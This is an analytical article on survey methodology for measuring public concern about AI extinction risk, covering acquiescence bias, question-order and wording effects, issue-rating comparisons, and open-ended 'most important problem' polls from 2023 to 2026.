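In July 2023, 70% of voters agreed with the CAIS statement. If 45% had agreed with a reversed version (a hypothetical figure, since nobody asked), *a* would be 15% and π about 65%. Out of 100 voters, 15 would agree with anything, 55 would hold the view and 30 would reject it. So 70 would agree with the original statement (15 + 55) and 45 with the reversal (15 + 30).

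The difference between *F* and π is *a*(1 − π), so acquiescence inflates rare views much more than common ones. If *a* is 15%, a view that 65% of the other respondents hold gets 70% agreement, while a view that 5% of them hold gets 19%. This is one reason acquiescence is a serious problem in research on conspiracy theories. Among questions about AI, it should most distort the results of those about unusual beliefs.

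The correction assumes that the two halves of the sample are comparable and that the statements are true opposites. Random assignment makes the halves comparable, apart from chance differences. With 500 people in each half and no weighting, the 15% in the example has a margin of error of about ±6 points. Roper's questions don't meet the second assumption, since 54% and 25% give an *a* of −21%, which is impossible for a share of people.

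The formula *F* + *R* − 1 also assumes that everyone picks a side. If some respondents are neutral or unsure, it gives *a* minus their share, so 15% acquiescence and 15% neutral answers would produce an estimate of zero. Pollsters can avoid this by using the acquiescence gap, which is the share agreeing with the original minus the share disagreeing with the reversal. People who disagree with everything also cancel out an equal number who agree with everything, and the gap doesn't correct for this.

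The 65% describes the whole public only if the 15 acquiescent voters, who agree with anything, would on reflection divide like the other 85. This is the hardest assumption to check. The true figure could be anywhere from 55%, if none of the 15 held the view, to 70%, if all of them did. Hill and Roberts propose a correction that amounts to averaging the 70% who agree with the original statement and the 55% who disagree with the reversed one. The result is 62.5%, which in effect splits the acquiescent voters evenly between the two sides. Saris and colleagues object to balancing statements in this way, arguing that there is no reason to believe such people belong in the middle.

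### How far the findings apply to AI extinction

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned respondents to either a statement about extinction from AI or its reversal. Kestin and Soares used only the original wording of the CAIS statement, as did the national polls. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) included similar items, such as whether people may become unable to turn off sufficiently advanced AI, but it tested the effect of describing AI in humanlike terms. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) included both worried statements and dismissive ones, such as that human-level AI is "too far away to be worth worrying about", but none was a reversal of another.

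An older American experiment with 2,000 people varied the subject of a statement instead of its direction. *Appendix C* by GovAI, an AI governance research group, shows that people agreed about as strongly with the statement that the technology should be carefully managed whether it named AI, robots, or both. They may have viewed AI and robots the same way, or they may simply have agreed with whatever statement they saw.

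The CAIS statement would be awkward to reverse. Inserting "not" would force respondents who worry about AI risk to disagree with a negative statement. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that the most common objection was that other problems matter more. Some people who hold this view might also disagree that AI extinction risk should *not* be a global priority. Each person who rejected both versions would offset one who agreed with both, making the tendency to agree look weaker than it is.

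Cruz and colleagues generally prefer to show each respondent both sides, as the American National Election Studies did in 2020. A pollster could ask whether respondents are closer to thinking that governments around the world should make reducing extinction risk from AI a priority, or that governments should leave it to the companies and to ordinary regulation. To test how much the format affects answers, the pollster could give a third of the sample this question, a third the original statement and a third its reversal.

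Until someone runs such an experiment, the gaps found on other subjects give a rough idea of what to expect. The table applies them to the 70% result:

| Source of the gap | Gap in points | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| Cruz and colleagues, Bovitz panel | 4.9 | 68% |
| Cruz and colleagues, Lucid | 11.7 | 66% |
| Schuman and Presser, blame for crime | 16.4 | 64% |
| Hill and Roberts, accepting election defeat | 28 | 58% |
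| Hill and Roberts, FBI and Clinton's emails | 42 | 48% |

The item on election defeat may be the closest in form to the CAIS statement, because both are about what somebody *should* do and are easy to approve of. 80% agreed that presidential candidates should accept a narrow defeat, but only 52% disagreed that they "need not" accept one. The two wordings aren't quite opposites, so acquiescence probably doesn't account for the whole 28-point difference.

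A majority of voters still held the view after correction only if fewer than 40% of all voters were people who agree with anything. Only the most extreme gaps in these experiments are that large, and they came from hard questions of fact. The CAIS statement was unfamiliar in 2023 and is fairly complicated, both of which encourage acquiescence. But respondents had to make a value judgment rather than recall a detail they half remembered, and Hill and Roberts note that people may defer less in an online survey than to an interviewer in the room. A correction of 2 to 12 points seems reasonable, with the lower half of that range more likely for a good panel.

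Acquiescence may also have declined since then as more people have formed opinions about AI, which would complicate comparisons over time. If the share who agree with anything fell from 15% to 5% while everyone else's views stayed the same, agreement would drop from 70% to about 66%, and a pollster might mistakenly report that concern had fallen.

These corrections are all far too small to explain why only 1% of Americans name technology as the country's most important problem. For 70% agreement to reflect only 1% real support, almost 70% of voters would have to agree with any statement they were given.

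## Experiments and comparisons on wording and question order

Besides people's tendency to agree, survey answers also depend on the questions that come first, the facts a question mentions and the name it gives to the technology. Pollsters can measure all these effects by randomly assigning people to different versions of a survey. Separate polls usually differ in their samples, dates and answer options too, so comparing them can suggest that wording mattered but can't prove it. Much of the evidence on AI extinction questions comes from such comparisons.

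### How earlier questions change later answers

Most people don't search their memory thoroughly when they answer a survey. They tend to rely on whatever comes to mind first, which may be the subject of an earlier question. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* reports that in a Pew poll from December 2008, 88% of respondents were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country when they were asked immediately after a question about President George W. Bush's performance, compared with 78% when they were not.

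An earlier question can also set a standard of comparison. In 2003, 37% of Americans favored legal agreements giving gay couples the same rights as married couples, but 45% did when asked right after a question about same-sex marriage, presumably because the agreements seemed moderate next to marriage. Survey researchers call this a contrast effect. In an assimilation effect, answers to the two questions become more similar. In November 2008, for example, 66% said Republican leaders should work with Barack Obama, but 81% did when asked after a question about whether Democratic leaders should work with Republicans.

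An earlier question that mentions experts' warnings could make the dangers of AI easier to recall. An earlier question about nuclear war could make AI look harmless by comparison, or it could make extinction from any cause seem more plausible. Smith, in *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects*, quotes Schuman and Presser's warning that order effects can be very large and are difficult to predict.

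### YouGov's two polls on human extinction

On April 3, 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were, if at all, about the "possibility" of AI causing the end of the human race. Of these, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, or 46% in total.

The question drew criticism on social media and in the press, partly because of what respondents saw before it. They first answered a question about whether AI would overtake human intelligence, then read that more than 1,000 technology leaders wanted a six-month pause in some AI development because of "profound risks to society and humanity".

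Another objection to the question is that its wording treated extinction from AI as possible and let people say only how they felt about it. People could answer that they were not concerned because they considered extinction impossible, or because they thought it likely and had made peace with it. Those who had never considered the idea might infer from being asked about it that it was a serious possibility. In the survey for *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents placed AI on a seven-point scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk". That wording is more even-handed, but it can't show what people think about extinction.

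YouGov responded to the criticism with a new poll a few days later:

| | April 3 | April 7–11 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 20,810 adults | 1,000 adult citizens |
| Earlier questions | AI overtaking human intelligence; pausing AI development | The end of humanity from any cause |
| Option to call extinction from AI impossible | No | Yes (10% chose it) |
| Other possible causes in the poll | None | Eight |
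| Very concerned about AI | 19% | 18% |
| Somewhat concerned about AI | 27% | 28% |

The total was 46% both times, and YouGov concluded that the result had held up despite the changes. The headline figure did hold up, but several features changed at once, and their effects could have canceled out. Removing the technology leaders' warning probably lowered concern, if it had any effect. Starting with the end of humanity may have raised it by getting people to think about extinction. Respondents also judged how likely each cause was before rating their concern, and someone who has just called extinction from AI "somewhat likely" may feel obliged to be concerned about it. For example, both polls would have shown 46% if the warning had added eight points on April 3 and the other changes had added eight points in the new poll.

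The option to call extinction impossible probably made less difference than it seems. People who chose it skipped the question about concern, but most of them would presumably have said they weren't concerned. Sampling error could also hide a real difference of about three points in either direction.

YouGov could have tested question order in the original poll. If a random half of the 20,810 respondents had answered the extinction question first, the difference between the halves would have had a margin of error of only about ±1.4 points before weighting. This design would also have held the date, the population and the other questions constant.

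Unlike the original, the new poll compared AI with other dangers. AI came fifth of the nine causes. About 66% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, and as many about a world war, while 53% were concerned about a pandemic and 52% about climate change. An act of God (42%), an asteroid (37%), a global inability to have children (31%) and an alien invasion (25%) came below AI. One in ten respondents were concerned about all nine, so their concern about AI is little evidence of how they rank it.

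Early in the YouGov poll, before it mentioned any cause, only 43% of respondents were concerned about the end of the human race. Later, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it, although anyone who fears that should also fear the end of the human race. YouGov saw this as an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event to be more likely than a general one that includes it. People may instead have answered the nuclear question with nuclear war in mind, which would be terrible even if humanity survived. Similarly, the concern people report about extinction from AI could include concern about lost jobs or surveillance.

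A randomized test by Pew Research Center found a similar pattern in 2002. Pew asked half the sample whether President Bush should concentrate more on domestic policy or on foreign policy, and 34% chose foreign policy. For the other half, Pew replaced "foreign policy" with "the war on terrorism", and 52% chose it. Naming a specific danger can evidently make it seem more important than the broader subject it belongs to.

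The word "concerned" is also ambiguous. Rethink Priorities pointed out that people might use it to express how likely they thought extinction was, how bad it would be, or how anxious they felt. Still, the question gives fairly stable results. When YouGov asked it again in November 2023, 43% of 1,989 adults said they were very or somewhat concerned.

### Alarming headlines and humanlike descriptions

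Later experiments give some idea of how much the technology leaders' warning could have mattered. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three randomized studies that recruited 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI threatening human existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

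The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one study and 0.25 in another. An effect of 0.25 is equivalent to one person in four moving up one step. On a ten-point scale, the effect was 0.31 points, which is smaller relative to the length of the scale and wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. These are modest effects for five headlines, so a single sentence about an open letter may well have had a smaller one. But the studies measured beliefs about what AI can do, and concern may respond differently.

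Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from problems such as bias and misinformation. They found no consistent sign that it does, and participants still rated the immediate harms as more likely than extinction. This is good evidence that extinction headlines don't make people dismiss other harms, but weaker evidence about priority, because someone might rate misinformation the same as before and still move extinction above it when forced to choose.

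In another set of randomized tests, the style of the text made little difference. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 718 Americans read seven or eight pages about chatbot technology or recommendation systems. Half the packets used humanlike language, such as describing how models "think", and the rest made the same points in plainer terms. The researchers used Bayes factors, which measure how many times better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. When they combined the two technologies, the results for 12 of the 13 outcomes, including loss of human control over AI, favored the hypothesis that the language made no difference.

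Another 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe from AI. Afterward, they had a more negative view of AI's effect on society, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favor of a change. They also had less faith in safety testing, while the results on loss of control were inconclusive. The study compared the same people before and after reading, which gives weaker evidence than comparing randomly assigned groups. The items on safety testing also differed before and after, so part of that change may reflect the different questions. The item on society was the same both times, which makes that result more convincing.

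### Support for a six-month pause

The pause question is a better test of wording, because YouGov randomly assigned respondents in its follow-up poll to one of three versions. In the table, these are the rows for April 7–11:

| Poll in 2023 | What the question mentioned | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 3 | The leaders' letter and its warning | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, April 7–11 | Neither side's arguments | 57% | 22% |
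| YouGov, April 7–11 | The letter, in the same words as on April 3 | 61% | 19% |
| YouGov, April 7–11 | The letter and its critics | 60% | 20% |
| Rethink Priorities, later in April | "Some" leaders in favor, others against | 51% | 25% |

(Rethink Priorities gives the range for YouGov's three versions as 58–61%.)

YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, "at least for the wording tested". But only about 330 people answered each version, so the difference between any two results has a margin of error of roughly ±7 points. Mentioning the letter might have had no effect or might have raised support by as much as 11 points.

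Between YouGov's two polls, support for the original wording fell from 69% on April 3 to 61% about a week later. This gap was larger than any among the three versions and is probably too large to be due to chance. The first poll came soon after the open letter, while the letter was in the news. The question followed one about AI overtaking human intelligence in the first poll, and questions about human extinction in the second. The figures can't show whether the news, the question order or the switch from polling adults to polling citizens caused the drop.

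Rethink Priorities found 51% support among 2,444 adults and suggested that its more neutral wording might explain the lower figure. Its question described the supporters as "some" technology leaders instead of more than 1,000 and gave the opposing view. But YouGov's randomized test makes this explanation less likely, because support was only one point lower when the question included critics. Rethink Priorities also offered a neutral answer, which 20% chose, while YouGov offered no midpoint. This difference doesn't seem to account for the gap either, because among people who took a side, support was 67% in the Rethink Priorities poll and 75% for YouGov's balanced version.

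Polls can get very different results even when their questions are similar. In January 2023, 55% of adults in a Monmouth University poll favored a federal agency to regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Rethink Priorities asked a very similar question in April, and 70% said yes. This 15-point gap is larger than the one over the pause. Opinion may have changed between January and April, and the pollsters recruited their samples differently.

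Support outweighed opposition by at least two to one in every version. The ratio was nearly as high when a survey listed by AI Impacts specified legal enforcement, with 49% supporting "a legally enforced pause" on advanced AI research and 25% opposing it. For a politician wondering whether voters would object to a pause, that consistency matters more than whether true support was 51% or 61%.

None of these questions asked people to accept a definite loss. YouGov's balanced version mentioned only vague economic and social benefits that critics feared losing. A specific loss can have a much larger effect. In a 2003 Pew survey, 68% favored military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq, but only 43% did when the question added that U.S. forces might suffer thousands of casualties. Support for a pause might also fall if the question named a specific loss.

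### What people take "AI" to mean

Respondents also have to decide what "AI" refers to. In 2018, GovAI randomly varied the technology named in its statement about careful management. The version that named AI drew 84% agreement, and the versions that named robots or "AI and robots" drew 82%. Each group had more than 650 people, and the differences were not statistically significant.

Respondents did distinguish between the terms in another randomized test in the same survey. Each respondent saw one of four terms and picked the technologies they thought used it. Of those shown "AI", 40% picked industrial robots, compared with 68% of those shown "robotics". For Google Search, the figures were 36% for "AI", 52% for "automation" and 22% for "robotics". The term made a clear difference for nine of the ten technologies, all except social robots.

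People distinguished between AI and robots but wanted careful management of both. Agreement was so high that it had little room to vary, and few people would object to managing a technology carefully. Everyone had also read the same description of AI earlier in the survey, which may have reduced the effect of which term the question used. A question with a less obvious answer, such as whether AI or robots could escape human control, might have shown a larger difference.

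In *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, Second Raven looked at what people have in mind when they answer questions about AI. It asked 500 American adults in October 2025 whether they agreed that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, a question the polling firm Ipsos had used before. Half agreed and 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked them what they had pictured. Most had thought of tools such as ChatGPT, while others mentioned virtual assistants, search engines, fitness trackers or medical tools. Some had a more abstract or futuristic idea of AI.

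The people who had considered effects on society gave very different answers from those who had considered only effects on individuals:

| What respondents considered | More benefits | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Only effects on individuals (64%) | 62% | 10% |
| At least some effects on society (36%) | 31% | 39% |

Second Raven went too far in attributing the contrast "entirely" to what people were thinking about, because nobody assigned them a way of thinking. Someone who already disliked AI may have been more likely to think of job losses, and people who explain an answer afterward may give reasons that didn't influence it. A fairer test would ask a random half of the sample about effects on their own lives and the other half about effects on society.

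The interviews came after the question, so they couldn't have affected the original answers, but they could affect later ones. *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys* (Austin, Hohe and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized test of this with 2,243 people. Respondents who answered questions on immigration and tariffs and then explained their views to an AI interviewer gave more polarized answers when asked again. A pollster who wanted both an interview like this and a ranking of issues would do better to put the ranking first.

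The pollster's description of AI may also matter. In Monmouth's poll, which described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", 9% expected AI to do more good than harm. Three months later, 48% did in a Rethink Priorities poll. Rethink Priorities suggested that Monmouth's description might bring hostile machines to mind. The Rethink Priorities poll also offered more answer options, which let people lean only slightly toward good or harm. This may explain why 19% of its respondents expected equal amounts of each, compared with 46% of Monmouth's. Because these were separate polls, it is unclear how much of the 39-point gap was due to the description.

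The ambiguity of "AI" can also affect measures of priority. A person who ranks "AI" near the bottom of a list of national problems might be thinking of a helpful chatbot and still be very worried about systems that nobody can shut down. A question about priority should name the risk as well as the technology.

### Time limits and number formats

Answers about the chance of extinction depend on the time span in the question. In YouGov's follow-up poll, which set no time limit, 44% considered it at least somewhat likely that AI would wipe out humanity. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 22% thought this at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9% within 10 years. The 22% and 9% come from the same respondents, but the 44% is not directly comparable with them because the two polls used different answer scales.

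People asked about both 10 and 50 years can tell that the pollster expects their answers to differ, but people who see only one time span may pay it little attention. GovAI tested this by asking whether AI and automation would create or destroy more jobs, randomly assigning respondents to see no time limit or a limit of 10, 20 or 50 years. It found no significant difference between the groups, which had about 500 people each. The question was about jobs rather than extinction, but the result suggests caution about polls that measure the risk by a single date, such as 2100.

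The way a question presents probabilities can have a much larger effect. The organizers of a forecasting tournament on existential risk also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, the organizers showed people from the same group the odds of other events, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and then asked for the risk in the form "1 in X". The median was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. Because the follow-up made both changes at once, it can't show which had the greater effect.

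The median estimate for extinction from any cause was 5% in one answer format and 1 in 15 million in the other. The estimates for AI were 2% and 1 in 30 million, and neither is a reliable measure of how dangerous people think AI is. The comparison between risks changed much less, with the estimate for AI equal to 40% of the total in the first format and 50% in the second. People who can't put a meaningful number on a risk may still have a fairly steady idea of how it compares with others.

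## Rating AI and other issues one at a time

Pollsters who ask people to rate AI can also ask them to rate inflation, health care or nuclear weapons on the same scale. The other ratings provide a baseline, which polls on the CAIS statement lack. If 60% call AI very important, that puts it well below health care if health care gets 90%, but well above it if health care gets 40%. But respondents can still call every issue on the list very important.

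Many people rate nearly every issue as important when they rate issues one at a time. Shortly before the 2018 midterm elections, Gallup (2018) asked registered voters about 12 issues, and majorities described 11 of them as extremely or very important to their vote. The exception was the investigation into Russian involvement in the 2016 election, at 45%.

### Non-differentiation

Some of those voters no doubt cared about all 12 issues. Others may have given every issue the same score to save effort, which survey researchers call non-differentiation. This is especially easy when the items are in a grid, because respondents can click down one column without reading the rows. They may choose any point on the scale, but choosing the top score for every item makes a risk look most urgent.

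Respondents who give every issue a top score inflate low figures more than high ones, as acquiescence does. Suppose 85% of respondents in a poll rated the economy highly and 35% rated AI highly, but one in ten gave every issue a top score, the same share who were concerned about all nine dangers in YouGov's poll. Among everyone else, the figures would be 83% and 28%, so the gap between the issues would be 56 points instead of 50. This kind of non-differentiation makes the issues look closer than they are, but it can't change their order.

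The lowest-rated item also limits how many people could have rated every item highly, since they must have rated that one highly too. In Gallup's 2018 poll, 45% rated the lowest-rated item highly, so many respondents could still have answered carelessly.

Analysts who have each person's answers can correct for the habit by subtracting that person's average score. For example, one voter might give the economy 5 out of 5, health care 5 and AI 4, while another gives them 3, 2 and 3. The first voter gave AI the higher score but rated it lowest of the three issues, while the second rated it joint highest. After the correction, AI scores −0.7 for the first voter and +0.3 for the second. The correction doesn't help with someone who gives everything a 5, because all of that person's scores become zero.

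### AP-NORC's two polls in autumn 2026

AP-NORC polled 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28 about the government's approach to AI, and 8 in 10 called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important. Slightly under half rated competition with China highly, and several other aims fell in between. According to Ortutay and Sanders, most adults gave high ratings to minimizing environmental harm and growing the U.S. economy, and about half did so for promoting technological innovation.

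That order could help an official drafting an AI policy, but the ratings don't show which aim people would give up if two conflicted. At least a quarter of adults must have rated both human control and competition with China highly. Those aims could conflict if keeping control required slowing AI development, which President Trump has opposed on the grounds that China would gain an advantage.

Similar ratings can also hide disagreement about what to do. Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans gave high importance to human control, but 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly.

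AP-NORC's next poll, of 1,119 adults from October 8 to 12, compared AI with other political issues. EconoTimes gives these results, with a margin of error of ±3.9 points:

| Issue | Among the most important for their vote |
|---|---|
| The economy | 85% |
| The cost of living | 84% |
| Health care | 69% |
| The Iran war | 64% |
| Artificial intelligence | 35% |

The percentages add up to 337%, so the average respondent counted more than three of these five issues among the most important. Only 15% of respondents left out the economy, so at most 15% counted AI but not the economy. At least another 20% counted both, and their answers don't show which of the two they would rank higher.

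In September, people rated goals for AI policy, and keeping AI under human control rated higher than growing the economy. Two weeks later, in October, people rated what should decide a vote, and the economy was 50 points ahead of AI. The results probably differ because the questions were different, not because people changed their minds. Someone can think human control is the most important goal of AI policy without thinking that AI should decide their vote. The October poll is therefore much better evidence of how AI compares with other causes, even though its figure for AI is less than half as high.

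### Comparing AI's position across polls

Raw percentages from different polls are hard to compare because pollsters set different thresholds for "important". In a Pew Research Center survey, 84% of registered voters called the economy "very important" to their vote (Hartig, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, 2026). Clear majorities of both parties' voters said the same about the future of democracy.

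In Gallup's poll of registered voters from October 1 to 19, 47% rated the situation in Iran "extremely important", the strictest category, and 30% gave the construction of data centers that rating. AP-NORC's figure for the Iran war was 17 points higher, probably in large part because people choose AP-NORC's "among the most important" more readily than Gallup's "extremely important".

For the same reason, Gallup's 30% for data centers doesn't necessarily mean that they mattered less to voters than AI did in AP-NORC's poll. Both polls also asked about Iran, so its ratings can serve as a baseline. AI got a little over half as many high ratings as Iran in AP-NORC's poll, and data centers got nearly two-thirds as many as Iran in Gallup's. Relative to Iran, data centers rated slightly higher than AI, although their raw figure was lower. The comparison is approximate, because AP-NORC surveyed all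 adults and Gallup only registered voters.

Relative positions also help when one group rates most issues higher than another does. In *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026), Gallup reported that Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did. One possible reason is that they cared more about the election. *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Pew's autumn survey, supporters of Democratic candidates for the House of Representatives were 17 points more likely than Republican supporters to be "extremely motivated" to vote. If Democrats rated AI 10 points higher than Republicans in such a poll, the gap might have little to do with AI. Comparing AI with the other issues within each party would remove much of this effect.

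AI's position relative to other issues can also mislead, because it may change when views on AI don't. Gallup noted in 2018 that voters had generally rated the economy as more important when it was doing badly. Kiley and colleagues describe growing negativity about both the economy and the conflict with Iran in autumn 2026, so AI was being compared with two unusually pressing issues. An economic recovery or a peace agreement could move AI up the list without making anyone more worried about it.

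### AI among 15 global risks in 2018

GovAI's 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans is an early example of rating AI against other dangers. Respondents first read that a global risk was an event that could significantly harm at least 10% of the world's population (*Appendix B* of the report gives the wording). Each person then saw five risks, randomly selected from 15, one at a time, which prevented people from clicking down a column of answers.

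For each risk, respondents chose one of seven ranges for the chance that it would happen within 10 years. They then rated how large the negative impact would be, from minimal (0) to catastrophic (4). The averages below use the survey's own numerical codes and leave out people who answered "I don't know":

| Risk | Average likelihood | Average impact | Share choosing "catastrophic" |
|---|---|---|---|
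| Major natural disasters | 70% | 2.9 | 27% |
| Large-scale cyber attacks | 69% | 2.9 | 23% |
| Failure to address climate change | 56% | 2.2 | 14% |
| Spread of infectious diseases | 50% | 2.7 | 21% |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 48% | 3.1 | 38% |
| Harmful consequences of synthetic biology | 44% | 2.3 | 11% |
| Harmful consequences of AI | 44% | 2.2 | 15% |

Respondents rated AI and synthetic biology the least likely of the 15 risks. For impact, they rated AI second from last, just above failure to address climate change. In 2018, Americans thought harm from AI was somewhat less likely than harm from infectious diseases or weapons of mass destruction, and that it would do less damage. The CAIS statement later placed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

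In these results, about 63% of respondents expected at least a moderate impact if AI caused widespread harm. This was the lowest figure for any of the 15 risks, and the figure for natural disasters was 86%. Without these comparisons, the 63% could suggest substantial concern about AI.

AI's rank also depended on the statistic used. Its average rating was low, but a minority of respondents took the danger very seriously. When ranked by the share who chose "catastrophic", AI was ahead of synthetic biology and climate inaction and about level with a global recession.

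Some respondents seem not to have rated the event the question described. The survey defined the AI risk as consequences that cause "widespread harm to humans, the economy, and the environment", yet 22% said the impact would be minimal or minor, compared with 7% for natural disasters. Perhaps these respondents were rating AI as they knew it in 2018, when the survey's examples included spam filters and movie recommendations. They may also have used the impact scale to express disbelief that AI could do so much harm.

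The survey predates COVID-19 and ChatGPT, so it can't show where people would place AI now. Repeating it with the same design would show whether AI had risen relative to the other 14 risks or whether people had become more worried about all of them.

### Jobs, electricity and extinction

A high rating for "AI" doesn't show which consequences of AI people had in mind. Some may have been thinking of data centers. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 72% of adults opposed building an AI data center in their community, and the federal Energy Information Administration has linked growth in electricity use to such projects. Someone worried about a higher electricity bill could rate both data centers and AI as extremely important without having thought about extinction.

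Data from 2025 suggest that extinction may be one of the weaker reasons for concern about AI, at least for motivating people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk, which includes human extinction.

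The researchers used best-worst scaling. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four messages chosen at random, and in each question picked the messages most and least likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. Each message appeared about three times per person, which gave the researchers enough comparisons to score it.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. Trippenbach and colleagues' results show that existential risk came fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24, although they write in their abstract that it was the weakest theme "across all demographics".

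Levels of concern about these harms look much closer when people rate each one separately. In a survey of five countries in June 2025, 57% of people were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60% of people in various polls were concerned about losing control of AI. These figures would give a campaigner little reason to choose one subject over another. The researchers argue that ratings suffer from "top-box inflation", in which too many items get the highest scores, and that forcing people to choose avoids this. The surveys differ, so the comparison is loose, but the similar figures are consistent with non-differentiation.

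The message test is a limited guide to what people fear. Someone might consider extinction the worst possible outcome and still doubt that signing a petition would prevent it. Three messages are a small sample of the ways to describe a risk. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. Without it, that theme would have scored about zero, meaning that people picked its messages as best and worst almost equally often. Trippenbach and colleagues had already argued in the paper that warnings of extinction put people off, and a researcher with the opposite view might have written stronger ones. Because every message was about AI, the results can't show how these harms compare with inflation or health care.

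They also do not show that people dismiss extinction. In Quinnipiac University's September 2026 poll, 73% of adults were concerned about a potential threat from AI to human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said that Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. The 73% is about twice the share who counted AI among the most important issues for their vote in AP-NORC's October poll. If both figures are roughly right, at least half of those concerned about human survival did not count AI among their most important issues.

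Pollsters could learn more by splitting "AI" into separate items, such as job losses, electricity costs and human extinction, and having people rate each on the same scale as inflation and health care. A 35% rating for AI as a whole could come mostly from people worried about their jobs or mostly from people worried about extinction, and the two groups would want very different laws.

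## Asking people to name the most important problem themselves

Some people rate AI as important when a pollster brings it up, but very few name it when asked to come up with a problem themselves.

### How Gallup asks and counts

Gallup's interviewers phone a random sample of adults and ask, without offering a list of answers, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" In July 2026 they interviewed 1,200 people (Gallup, 2026). Gallup sorts the answers into 48 named categories, from "Fuel/Oil prices" to "Lack of respect for each other".

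None of Gallup's categories is for AI. The closest is "Advancement of computers/technology", which 1% of respondents named in August and September 2026, the latest months in Gallup's table. In May, June and July the figure was below 0.5%, which Gallup prints as an asterisk. The category never rose above 1% between November 2025 and September 2026, based on this table and results that Gallup (2026) released in May.

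The move from an asterisk to 1% may be mostly due to rounding. Gallup reports any share from 0.5% up to 1.5% as 1%, and 0.5% of 1,200 people is six people, so one more respondent naming technology can change the published figure. If the true share had been 0.5% throughout, Gallup would have reported 1% in about half of the months by chance, and it did so in four of the 11. Two months in a row at 1% are therefore weak evidence that concern was growing.

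Gallup asks for the "most important problem" but counts more than one answer from people who name several. The July percentages add up to 133%, or about 1.3 answers per person. The 1% for technology can therefore include people who named another problem first, so the share who named technology first could be smaller.

The category is also a poor fit for AI. It would presumably include complaints about smartphones, while an answer that AI was destroying jobs might fall under "Unemployment/Jobs". Other answers about AI could be in "Other non-economic". But in September, technology and unemployment each stood at 1% and "Other non-economic" at 5%, so even if all those answers had been about AI, the total would have been about 7%.

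Low figures on this question are normal. In September, 30% of respondents named the government or poor leadership, 13% the high cost of living and 10% immigration. Only 3% named health care, although 69% of adults counted it among the most important issues for their vote in AP-NORC's October rating. A much smaller share, 35%, counted AI among the most important issues in that rating.

### Open questions from other pollsters

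In December 2025, AP-NORC (2025) asked 1,146 adults to name up to five problems "facing the United States and the world today" that they would like the government to work on in 2026. Among those who gave at least one valid answer, 3% (27 people) named something in the category "Technology/social media/AI", and some of them may have meant social media.

Gallup's technology figure for the same month was 1%, but its respondents gave far fewer answers. Gallup's categories added up to 143%, while AP-NORC's added up to more than 400%. Technology made up about 0.7% of all answers in both polls. Rounding makes Gallup's figure very approximate, but the difference between Gallup's 1% and AP-NORC's 3% probably comes more from the number of answers than from the wording.

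In July, Pew Research Center (2026) asked half of its sample, 1,793 adults, which single issue they most wanted their local candidates for Congress to discuss before the election. Pew sorted 2% of the answers into a category called "Tech/AI". The wording may have slightly raised this share, since people might want to hear about a subject because candidates neglect it.

In Pew's survey, 27% of respondents didn't know or gave no answer, compared with 3% who had no opinion in Gallup's July poll. Most of Pew's respondents took the survey online, where there is no interviewer waiting for a reply and it is easy to leave a box empty. When Pew asked registered voters a similar question by phone in 2018, only 5% gave no answer. Among those who answered in 2026, the share for technology and AI was closer to 3%.

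Small figures like these are easy to miss. The chart in Pew Research Center's *Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms* (2026) includes only answers given by at least 4% of registered voters, so AI doesn't appear.

The October Economist/YouGov poll asked its open question near the start, long before four questions about AI, so those questions could not have reminded anyone of the subject. But the published results have no category for AI or technology, so there is no figure for AI to compare with the others.

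| Poll | What people had to name | Answers counted | Category | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, September 2026 | The country's most important problem today | One or more | Advancement of computers/technology | 1% |
| Pew Research Center, July 2026 | The issue candidates should talk about | One | Tech/AI | 2% |
| AP-NORC, December 2025 | Problems for the government to work on in 2026 | Up to five | Technology/social media/AI | 3% |
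| The Economist/YouGov, October 2026 | The most important problem facing the U.S. today | Not stated | None for AI | Not published |

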